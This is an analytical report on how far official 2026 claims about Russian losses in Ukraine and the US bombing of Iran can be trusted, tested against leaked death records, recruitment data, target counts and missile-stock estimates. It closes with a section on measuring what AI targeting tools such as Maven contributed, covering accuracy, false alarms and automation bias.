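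The figure of 35,200 for one month in the spring also conflicts with the ministry's later claim that losses to drones were highest in March, at almost 34,000. Either the ministry revised its numbers or the newspaper attributed losses from all weapons to drones.

Drone hits of all kinds, including hits on trucks, depots and other drones, rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Over the same period, drones killed or badly wounded an average of only about 30,000 soldiers a month, with a peak in March. The extra hits were mostly on other targets, which may be a sensible use of drones, since a destroyed truck can leave a whole company without ammunition. But someone who used total hits to track progress towards 50,000 losses a month would have expected losses to more than double.

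Russian losses to drones may have risen in November. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, alone claimed to have struck more than 20,000 soldiers that month. The autumn total of more than 50,000 leaves about 15,000 a month for September and October.

The record also depended on Russian decisions. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that Russia lost 2,980 soldiers on 8 November, a one-day record, as negotiators prepared to meet in Abu Dhabi. Officers of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told him that Russian commanders had deadlines for taking ground and could not call off failing attacks. When an army attacks to improve its position in negotiations, its losses rise even if the defenders' drones are no better than before.

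The General Staff must have counted between about 46,000 and 49,000 Russian losses in December 2024, the previous record, because September 2026 did not break that record and October did. Russia therefore came close to 50,000 losses in a month more than a year before Zelensky set that goal, and it kept fighting. But that was only one month, and the plan is to keep losses at 50,000 every month.

### Leaked death records

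In the autumn of 2026, a leak gave outsiders an unusually good way to check these claims. On 1 November, news broke that two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, had broken into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, and taken nearly 11.7 million death records covering January 2021 to 29 September 2026. Silent Crow first counted more than 450,000 war dead, but The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026) notes that this count included civilians.

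Meduza and Mediazona, two Russian news outlets in exile, identified at least 490,000 dead soldiers by where and how each person had died and whether the record mentioned military service. The BBC counted 490,334 in the same data, according to CBS News' *More than 490,000 Russian soldiers have died during Ukraine war* (2026). The agreement shows that two teams sorted the records in much the same way, but not that the records are real. Better evidence for that comes from Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), which reports that the files matched the outlet's own list of dead soldiers, including names it had not yet published and that a forger could not have copied.

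Families and officials often register a death long after a soldier disappears. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) therefore adds an estimate for missing soldiers, whom its earlier studies, based mainly on inheritance cases, left out. The figure of 490,000 registered deaths is more certain than the roughly 210,000 added for the missing.

The General Staff's November totals imply that it had counted about 1.54 million Russian losses by the end of September. If 700,000 of those were deaths, about 1.2 soldiers were wounded for each one killed. Armies have often had two or three wounded per death, so Ukraine's total does not look inflated. It may leave out many lighter wounds, which would fit the "irrecoverably wounded" wording, or drones may kill a larger share of the people they hit.

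The leak casts doubt on Fedorov's use of the word "killed". Over the war's 55 months, 700,000 deaths average fewer than 13,000 a month. Losses have grown, so the recent average is higher, but 35,000 deaths in one month would be nearly three times the average for the whole war.

### Can Russia replace them?

Janis Kluge, who studies Russia's economy at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, estimates recruitment from regional spending on signing bonuses. In *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026), he puts new contracts at 30,200 in November and 327,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, 12 percent fewer than a year earlier. The eleven-month total averages just under 30,000 a month. The number of new men may be slightly lower, because some contracts go to soldiers Russia had already mobilised.

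Whether 50,000 losses a month exceed replacement depends on how many of the wounded return to the front. The table shows how the Russian force would change in a month, assuming 30,000 recruits and that 45 percent of reported losses are deaths, the share in the leaked records.

| Share of wounded who return | 46,230 losses (September) | 50,000 losses (the goal) | 63,000 losses (November's pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
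| None | −16,200 | −20,000 | −33,000 |
| 25% | −9,900 | −13,100 | −24,300 |
| 50% | −3,500 | −6,300 | −15,700 |
| 75% | +2,800 | +600 | −7,000 |

At 50,000 losses a month, the Russian force shrinks unless nearly three-quarters of the wounded return. The top row applies if the General Staff really counts only soldiers who will never fight again. The lower rows apply if its total includes lighter wounds, as the November wording implies. How officials define losses affects the result as much as the difference between September's losses and the goal.

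Western officials told The Guardian in August that Russia was losing about 6,000 more people a month than it recruited, according to UNITED24 Media's *Moscow’s Battlefield Losses Outpace Recruitment by 6,000 Troops a Month*. September's losses would give the same shortfall if about 40 percent of the wounded returned to duty. The officials may have used a different loss figure, so the match does not prove that 40 percent is right.

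Russian budget data provide another check. *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (Kluge, 2026) divides total spending on monthly payments for serving in the war by the payment per soldier, which gives an average force of 723,477 in 2025, up from 667,114 the year before. The data also allow a rough estimate of permanent losses among contract soldiers, by subtracting the growth in their numbers from the number recruited. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024 Russia paid at most 372,715 signing bonuses and its contract force grew by 190,404, so at most about 182,000 soldiers left, or 15,000 a month. Most were probably dead or badly wounded, but the figure also includes deserters and soldiers who moved to other duties, and it leaves out mobilised men.

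If Russia kept losing 16,200 more men a month than it recruited, its force would shrink by almost 200,000 in a year, more than a quarter of its 2025 size. That would be obvious in the payment data. Kluge considers only full-year spending reliable enough for the calculation, so the 2026 figures will be a good test once they are complete.

The analysts The Washington Post interviewed in the spring thought the losses were hurting Russia, but none expected its army to run out of men. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Russia could not build up reserves at that rate of loss and had postponed expanding its army. He also said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that Ukraine needed to strike further behind the front. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable to assume Russia was losing more men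 than it recruited, but added that its forces were "not significantly shrinking". Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, warned that Ukraine's reports did not separate dead from wounded and that some of the wounded might return. He still thought the trend favoured Ukraine.

Their views fit the middle rows of the table better than the top one. A force of more than 700,000 that loses 6,000 men a month shrinks by about a tenth in a year. That would make large offensives harder, but the force would still be far from collapse.

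### Advances that never happened

Losses are an incomplete measure, because an army can lose many men and still gain ground. False reports have made it harder to tell how much ground Russia has taken. In a September 2026 report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front line, Bern (2026) found that Russian sources increasingly used AI-generated or AI-altered video to claim places that their army had not seized (*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*).

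Faked videos of Russian soldiers raising flags grew out of an older trick. A few soldiers would slip between Ukrainian positions, unfurl a flag in front of a drone camera and run, and Russian sources would present the clip as proof that they held the village. Now someone can add the soldiers and the flag by computer. ISW identified at least 35 suspicious videos between 1 June and 30 August, according to *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. ISW thinks the real number may be much higher, but detection software can flag genuine videos as well as miss altered ones, so some of the rest may be genuine.

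Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, describes another clip, posted by a Russian military blogger on 15 November, of an alleged artillery strike in the city of Druzhkivka. The clip attributed the strike to Russia's 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

Some commanders may be using such videos to deceive their own superiors. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays ISW's assessment of 5 December, which cites the military analyst Rob Lee. He reported that Russia had removed the commander of a regiment near Dobropillia for submitting altered videos as evidence of advances. ISW treats the report as unconfirmed and could not tell whether the dismissal was part of a wider effort to stop false reporting. Russian military bloggers have long complained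 about false reports, which they call "pretty reports", and officers can now fabricate the video their superiors ask for as proof.

Ukrainian drone units also earn rewards for video, so they have a motive to fake it. There is no public evidence that they have. Delta's live feeds and the rule requiring at least two videos should make forgery harder than faking a clip for Telegram, but better software will weaken both checks over time.

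Faked videos are not the main reason Russia's official claims differ so much from outside estimates. President Vladimir Putin said on 1 October that his forces had captured 1,301 square kilometres in September. Slivochny Kapriz, a pro-Russian mapping project, estimated that Russian-held territory grew by 177 square kilometres. ISW found that Russia captured 175.54 square kilometres and lost 256.35, for a net loss of about 81. The two sources nearly agree on what Russia captured and seem to differ mainly over what Ukraine took back. Since they favour opposite sides, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that Putin's figure was several times too high.

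### The front, recruitment and the talks

Russia's advance slowed in 2026. Black Bird Group found in the spring that the offensive had clearly lost momentum since late 2025, and ISW's September figures showed Russia losing ground overall. This is the best evidence that Russian losses have had a military effect, though drone strikes on supplies and Ukrainian counterattacks could also explain some of the slowdown.

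Russian recruitment has fallen but not collapsed, and regions have had to pay more for fewer men. The average regional signing bonus reached 1.68 million roubles on 1 December, 31 percent more than a year earlier, and Kluge expects the total cost of recruitment to pass a trillion roubles in 2026. *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026* (Kluge, 2026) had already reported that officials in many regions were using more coercion to get men to sign.

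Russia could also replace more of its losses by ordering another mobilisation. The one in autumn 2022 raised 300,000 men, as many as Russia now recruits in ten months. Western officials think another would be politically and economically risky, partly because about a million people left the country after the last one, and Russia lacks the officers and equipment to train that many recruits. Putin had not ordered one as of 7 December, according to *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026), but he had just allocated a record 17 trillion roubles for military spending in 2027, which does not suggest that he is preparing to end the war.

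The talks had not produced peace either. Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, during the weeks of Russia's heaviest reported losses. Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, said afterwards that the sides could reach a deal before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). They had agreed on a large prisoner exchange but had made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees.

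In early December, American, European and Ukrainian officials met to agree on a common position, as Fenbert reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). France and the three Baltic states then called for an immediate ceasefire, which the Kremlin had previously dismissed as a temporary truce, according to RBC's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026). Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports that on 7 December the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said no new three-way talks were planned before the end of the year, but thought it too early to call the negotiations stalled.

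## Iran in 2026: targets struck and disputed missile stocks

Iran keeps missiles underground, where the United States cannot film them the way Ukraine can film the soldiers its drones hit. Two days after the war began, President Donald Trump put those missiles at the top of his objectives. In June he said about a fifth of them were left. In November an estimate from U.S. intelligence agencies suggested that Iran had at least half as many as before the war.

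The main events were:

- 28 February: US and Israeli forces begin bombing and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. His son Mojtaba succeeds him.
- 11 March: Trump says the United States has won.
- 25 March: Iran turns down an American proposal to end the war.
- Early April: Operation Epic Fury, the main American bombing campaign, ends after 38 days, and a shaky ceasefire follows.
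- Early June: Iran fires ballistic missiles at Kuwait. US forces bomb Iran again after losing an Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz.
- 17 June: Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sign a memorandum on ending the war and reopening the strait, with 60 days for further talks.
- 8 July: Trump declares the memorandum over. US forces go on to bomb Iran for thirteen nights in a row, until he orders a pause on 24 July.
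- 4 August: Trump and Iran's foreign ministry contradict each other about the state of the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Status of US-Iran talks uncertain as ship struck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).
- Late September: Trump rejects a ceasefire proposal while Iran still expects a reply, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.
- 4 December: Iran calls its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

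The June and July dates come from Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Iran War Update*, a bulletin from the Washington think tank JINSA.

### What the war was for

On the day the war began, Trump stated his first and broadest aim, writing that the bombing would continue until there was peace throughout the Middle East and the world. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, a critical article for The Intercept, compares this with the narrower aims that followed. Official statements add several more aims.

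| When and who | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| 28 February, Trump | Peace in the Middle East and the world |
| 28 February, CENTCOM | Dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus, starting with sites that posed an imminent threat |
| 2 March, Trump | Destroy Iran's missile capabilities, the first of several objectives |
| 24 March, Trump | No nuclear weapons and no uranium enrichment, which he said Iran had accepted |
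| May, Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM, looking back | Degrade Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders and threaten the region |
| 17 June, US–Iran memorandum | End the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz |
| July, CENTCOM | Degrade Iran's ability to attack ships in the strait |

CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) and its fact sheet of 6 April both used the verb "dismantle" to state the command's aim. In May, Cooper told the Senate that his forces had achieved their objectives, but according to the Department of War's account of his testimony, he said "degraded". This is a weaker claim, because almost any serious damage degrades an apparatus, even if it still works and so has not been dismantled. Cooper may have been paraphrasing classified objectives that used the weaker word from the start, but the public can judge him only by what his command published.

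### The argument over the nuclear sites in 2025

Americans had already disagreed in 2025 about how much damage US bombing had done in Iran. On 22 June, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, US bombers attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump called the sites "completely and totally obliterated". Within days, reporters obtained an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which judged with low confidence that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild the destroyed facilities. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

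These officials were partly answering different questions. Photographs can show whether a building has collapsed, but they can't confirm a forecast of how many months Iran would need to rebuild if it tried. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could not get into the bombed sites, had also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If Iran had moved it before the raid, the damage to the sites was weak evidence of how close the country was to a bomb.

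Bombing can reduce a government's ability to build a nuclear weapon while making it more eager to have one. Cooper said in May 2026 that Epic Fury had further lengthened the time Iran would need to make a weapon, but enriched uranium was still a key issue in the talks in June. In July, according to the JINSA bulletin, US intelligence believed that Mojtaba Khamenei was more willing to pursue nuclear weapons than his father had been.

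### What Maven did

On 11 March Cooper said his staff was using "a variety of advanced AI tools", which had cut work from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, gives the fullest account of these tools. The Maven Smart System was the central one, and Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, worked inside it as an extra layer of reasoning. Separate software from the defence company Anduril combined sensor data.

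The most specific claim about time came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations. He said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning about a missile battery is useful only if the crew gets it before they reach the battery, so faster delivery could easily have protected people even if it did nothing to win the war.

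No official has published how many of the targets the software found first, how many it only moved up the list, or how many were already in files planners had prepared before the war. The last group was probably large on the first day, since a military that chooses when to start a war normally has its opening targets ready.

### Counting targets

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. The later counts are CENTCOM's, from its fact sheets on the first 13 days and the first 29 days, Cooper's 25 March update and the 6 April fact sheet. The last column is calculated from these counts.

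| Date | Day of the war | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 March | 13 | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 25 March | 26 | More than 10,000 | 310 |
| 28 March | 29 | More than 11,000 | 330 |
| 6 April | 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The pace in the last nine days was less than a quarter of the first day's. Good targets may have been running short, but it is equally possible that crews were tired, that commanders were saving weapons, or that later targets moved around and took longer to find. The total alone doesn't show the slowdown or its cause, because it never falls.

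The count leaves out Israel's strikes. According to The Jerusalem Post, Cooper said the two countries together had struck thousands more. *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back '40 Years'*, an article on his prepared testimony in May, attributes 13,500 strikes and 10,200 sorties (flights by single aircraft) to American and Israeli forces together. These totals are puzzling given Israel's additional strikes, and on 28 March CENTCOM had already counted more than 11,000 combat flights by American forces alone. The article probably attributed American numbers to both countries, and the testimony may have counted only some kinds of flight.

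Cooper's update of 25 March also included measures closer to effects. According to NTD's *US Central Command* (2026), he reported that Iran's launches of missiles and drones were down by more than 90 percent, that 92 percent of its largest warships were gone, and that strikes had damaged or destroyed more than two-thirds of its missile, drone and naval factories and shipyards.

The warship figure is probably the most reliable, because large ships are few and hard to hide. It also fits the count of Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed, which rose from more than 90 on 12 March to more than 150 on 28 March and then levelled off, as one would expect if few were left. Cooper concluded that Iran could no longer meaningfully project naval power, but Iran did not need large warships to keep the Strait of Hormuz closed. It used missiles, drones and mines, and was still sending unmanned boats to lay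 mines in December.

The factory figure rose to more than 85 percent in the May testimony. "Damaged or destroyed" covers both a holed roof and a flattened plant, so the figure does not measure how much Iran can still make. In November, Bloomberg reported a separate estimate that Iran was making about 50 ballistic missiles a month. If those 50 were the surviving 15 percent of pre-war output, Iran would have been building over 330 a month before the war, or roughly its entire pre-war stock every nine months. It seems more likely that Iran had repaired some factories or that much of the damage was light.

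### A 90 percent fall in launches

Launches are fairly easy to count because radars and heat-sensing satellites detect them. It is harder to infer from the count how many launchers survive, as analysts found with Iraq's Scuds in 1991. Suppose Iran's launches depend on how many launchers work and how often crews use them. Launches would fall by 90 percent if a tenth of the launchers survived and crews used them as often as before, if half survived and crews used them a fifth as often, or if all survived and crews used them a tenth as often.

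Probabilities can show how much the fall should change someone's mind. The starting figures and chances in this table are invented, but readers can replace them with their own.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a 90% fall if true | Probability after the fall | Chance of the June and July launches if true | Probability after those launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes destroyed most launchers | 40% | 80% | 47% | 20% | 22% |
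| Most survived, but crews could not use them for a time | 30% | 70% | 31% | 60% | 43% |
| Most survived, and Iran held them back | 30% | 50% | 22% | 70% | 36% |

The fourth column is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of the fall (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 for the first row), divided by the sum of the three products, 0.68. The fall in launches therefore raises the probability that the strikes destroyed most launchers only from 40 to 47 percent, because launches would probably have fallen under the other explanations too. Crews may have been unable to fire because bombs had blocked tunnel entrances or cut their communications, or because aircraft overhead made it too dangerous to come out.

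Iran's actions after the bombing eased are more informative. Kuwait said on 3 June that it had intercepted 30 ballistic missiles, and the JINSA bulletin counted at least 366 Iranian missiles and drones between 7 and 27 July. These launches were unlikely if most launchers were gone, but still possible, because Iran had had three months for repairs and some of the 366 were drones, which need no large launcher. The launches reduce the probability of the first explanation to 22 percent. Someone who had started at 80 percent, with the other two explanations at 10 percent each, would still be at about 62 percent. Both people should lower their estimates, even if they still disagree.

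The percentage fall in missile launches also depends on the baseline. If a country fires 300 missiles on the first day of a war and 100 a day for the rest of the week, a later rate of 30 a day is 90 percent below the first day but 70 percent below the second. The fall also doesn't measure how dangerous each missile is. According to the JINSA bulletin, US officials said that in July Iran varied the flight paths and speeds of its missiles to confuse American defences.

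### How many missiles were left

The published estimates of Iran's stock are far apart.

| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May | Press reports that senators put to Cooper | Nearly three-quarters of missiles and launchers |
| May | Trump | 18% of missiles |
| 5 June | Trump | 21 or 22% of missiles |
| Early November | Estimate reported by Bloomberg | At least 1,700 ballistic missiles |
| 14 November | US intelligence, reported by the Wall Street Journal | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles |

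Trump's figures come from AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. He claimed to know what Iran had left "almost to the number", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*. By contrast, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that his intelligence agencies had low confidence in the November range, because it is hard to track which missiles are ready to launch and which are in storage. Satellites can photograph a collapsed tunnel entrance but not the missiles behind it. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

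In May, Cooper declined to give numbers in public but said that the open-source data were wrong (Jewish Insider, *Iranian capabilities severely degraded, CENTCOM head testifies*, 2026). He added that Iran could not then rebuild its stockpiles.

Ynet's Hebrew edition attributes the comparison with the pre-war stock to Simone Ledeen, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, not to the agencies. She said that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of what Iran had before the war. If she is right, Iran had fewer than 3,000 in February.

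If Iran started with 3,000 missiles, the most her comparison allows, Trump's 22 percent would have left it with 660 in June. At 50 new missiles a month, it would have had about 930 by mid-November, before subtracting any it fired in July. To reach even 1,500, it would have had to add about 160 a month. Trump's percentage, the production estimate and the November range therefore cannot all be right if they measure the same thing. The press reports from May fit better, since three-quarters of 3,000 is 2,250 and three-quarters of 2,000 is 1,500. This is not independent confirmation, because the May reports may rest on earlier work by the same agencies.

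But Trump and the agencies may have been counting different things. A missile behind a blocked tunnel entrance cannot be used until someone digs it out. An official counting usable missiles in June would have left it out, and an analyst in November would have included it. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran was also rebuilding its arsenal, more slowly than before the war and mainly from parts it had stored in advance. Cooper could have been right in May that Iran could not rebuild, even if the agencies were right in November that it was doing so.

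Israeli military officials also put the number of ballistic missiles at more than 1,500. American and Israeli agencies share intelligence, so the Israeli estimate adds less evidence than an independent count would.

### Why Cooper advised a halt

US forces had a narrower aim in July than in February. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) describes strikes on more than 300 targets in three nights, meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack ships in the strait. After nearly two weeks, Cooper advised the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House to stop, according to an Axios report that Ynetnews summarised. He thought the strikes had greatly reduced the threat to ships, but had hit most of the targets chosen for this campaign and reached the limit of their effectiveness. He saw no purpose in continuing unless Trump chose to resume the full war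 and attack the 20 percent of Epic Fury's targets that US forces had not yet struck.

If the 13,000 targets struck by April were 80 percent of the full list, the list had about 16,000 targets and about 3,000 remained. This is only a guess, because planners probably added targets during the war.

Cooper could run short of targets before ships could pass safely, because the list contained only places his staff knew about and thought worth bombing. Iran could move a launcher or bring out a boat that was never on the list. Ship traffic is a better measure of the July aim, and it was very low: the data firm Kpler counted seven commercial ships passing through the strait on 24 July, three on 25 July and seven on 26 July. Kpler may have missed ships that had switched off their tracking signals, and the American blockade of Iran's ports was also keeping some ships away.

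The pause had other reasons besides the shortage of targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had privately warned that the military was running low on the interceptor missiles that protect American and allied bases. NBC reported that US forces were already letting some Iranian missiles and drones through where no American troops were at risk. Cooper thought he could manage with fewer interceptors because heavier bombing would limit Iranian fire. Trump denied any shortage and said mediators had asked him to give talks another chance. Omani officials were in Tehran for negotiations at the time. Most of this account comes from anonymous officials, and the public evidence does not show which reason mattered most.

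### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern Iranian city of Minab. In a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Turse puts it at 150 to 175 civilians, most of them children. Several news organisations have quoted US officials confirming American involvement. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

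Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, which would be different failures. If an old record listed the site as military, officers working by hand from the same record could have chosen it too. If someone warned that it was a school, the fault lay with whoever received the warning. Software was a cause only if it put the site on the target list, moved it up, or left reviewers too little time or reason to check. A few records would probably settle the question: when the site entered the list, who or what proposed it, the date of the latest photograph, and how long each reviewer spent on it.

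Outside experts have commented without access to those records. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who recognised a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. His comparison comes from another war, so it is not evidence of how American officers chose this target. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He argued that AI that merely copies what staffs already do can speed up such mistakes, and that armed forces rarely ask developers for features to prevent them.

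People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The disaster at Minab alone doesn't show that software raised the risk. But striking faster leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a terrible mistake, whoever chooses it. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day would make its first such mistake after about ten days and could then look for others like it. A staff that strikes 1,000 a day would make its first on the first day, and might strike thousands more targets before anyone understood what went wrong.

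### Was the war "betrayed by AI"?

Newsweek's headline on 26 November overstated the article's findings. O'Connor writes that former officials thought the systems had largely done what their programmers intended. His main source, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, blames leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On that account, the software did its task, but leaders expected that to win the war.

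Some of the article's details need correcting. O'Connor writes that the target count reached 13,000 after one month, but CENTCOM reported about 11,000 on day 29 and 13,000 on day 38. He also writes that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted by July. According to fuller accounts, this was true of the limited campaign around the strait, while a fifth of the original list remained. He calls Minab an AI-linked miscalculation, which no published finding has confirmed.

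The case for success is stronger than the headline suggests. Cooper told senators, "We met every military objective for Epic Fury". In less than 40 days, American forces flew more than 10,000 combat flights over Iran, sank most of its large warships and damaged most of its arms factories. Iran's launches fell sharply during the bombing. By May, he said, its command network was "shattered" and it had only a "moderate, if not small" ability to strike the region. JNS's *US commander* (2026) quotes him calling this "a generational military defeat". A defender of the campaign could add that CENTCOM's job was to damage Iran's forces, and that peace and the reopening of the strait depended on political decisions.

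This case holds if the objective was to degrade Iran's forces in the spring, but it is much weaker if the effects had to last. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones in July, and in November US officials thought it had a formidable stock. The Revolutionary Guard, the core of the regime's security apparatus, was stopping tankers in the strait in July, so the campaign had not dismantled that apparatus either. The word "generational" also looks doubtful, given Ledeen's account of Iran rebuilding its arsenal in the eight months between the two wars.

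Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, even with help from AI. Measured against Trump's aims, he is right so far. But bombing also failed to produce peace in many wars before AI, so this failure is poor evidence about the AI software.

### The position in early December

The strait had become the main issue. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that commercial tankers were still coming under attack and that Iran would allow "no exceptions" to its seven conditions. The US blockade had turned back 163 vessels. Trump said that the blockade was choking Iran's economy and that he needed neither more bombing nor a deal. But he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government.

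Iran claimed that ships were hitting mines in the strait every day, a claim that would discourage other ships from using routes it had not approved. CENTCOM maintained that the strait was clear, which would encourage ships to use those routes, although US forces had destroyed mine-laying sea drones on 29 November and 3 December. Independent monitors struggled to confirm Iran's claims. Some crews reported hits but could not tell whether a mine or a missile had caused them.

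CENTCOM's shipping figures give a rough measure of progress. By its count, it had helped ships carry out 400 million barrels of crude oil between early May and 11 July, and 2 billion by 4 December. If this is one running total, about 1.6 billion barrels left the Gulf in the 146 days between those dates, or 11 million a day. That is a little over half the prewar flow through the strait, which was roughly 20 million barrels a day, about a fifth of the world's oil. This is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's description, eight days before the December figure, of a few tankers braving an effectively blockaded strait. Independent tanker-tracking data for the autumn could show which account is closer to the truth.

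## How to test what an AI tool contributed

The Maven Smart System supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Brian Hudson in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, swore in a court declaration that US forces had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about 500 targets a day. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff would have reached without the software, so neither figure measures the software's contribution.

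An evaluator has to answer three separate questions:

- Does the tool do its task well, such as finding missile launchers in photographs?
- Does it change what the command does, such as which targets it strikes and how soon?
- Does that change bring the stated aim nearer?

Software can find launchers reliably and still change nothing if the commander has no spare aircraft to attack them.

### Does the software find the right things?

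Armed forces rarely publish accuracy figures. Bloomberg obtained some in 2024 from the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that developed the Maven Smart System for targeting. Its soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

The comparison leaves out how well soldiers do when they use the software, the result that matters most to a commander. They might do better than both figures if people and software make different mistakes, or worse than they would alone if they copy the software's errors. The figures also go out of date. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes soldiers who noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and worked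 with the developers to improve them.

Software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It did well on images like its training images. On images from a different angle it was right about 25 percent of the time, while reporting about 90 percent confidence.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 198, or 2 percent, of the other 9,900 vehicles. It flags 288 vehicles in total, and fewer than a third are launchers. A test on 100 launchers and 100 lorries would have produced 90 correct flags and two false ones. Developers should therefore test on a realistic mixture of vehicles and report missed targets and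 false alarms separately.

A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) urged the Pentagon to develop tools to measure and predict its algorithms' accuracy. However, better accuracy would not prevent all civilian deaths. According to a review in Inside Story, some do not result from errors, because armed forces sometimes attack civilian sites deliberately or put military sites next to them.

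### Do officers trust it too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

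People can trust AI advice too little or too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. However, these were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists automation bias among the risks of military AI and recommends training and certifying operators, but does not report how often officers accept bad advice.

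An exercise could measure what an AI tool contributed. In the invented example below, the software has labelled 100 vehicles as military or civilian. The instructors know that 80 labels are right and have deliberately included 20 wrong ones.

| | Trusting team | Sceptical team |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right label (out of 80) | 76 | 56 |
| Rejects a wrong label (out of 20) | 6 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 74 |

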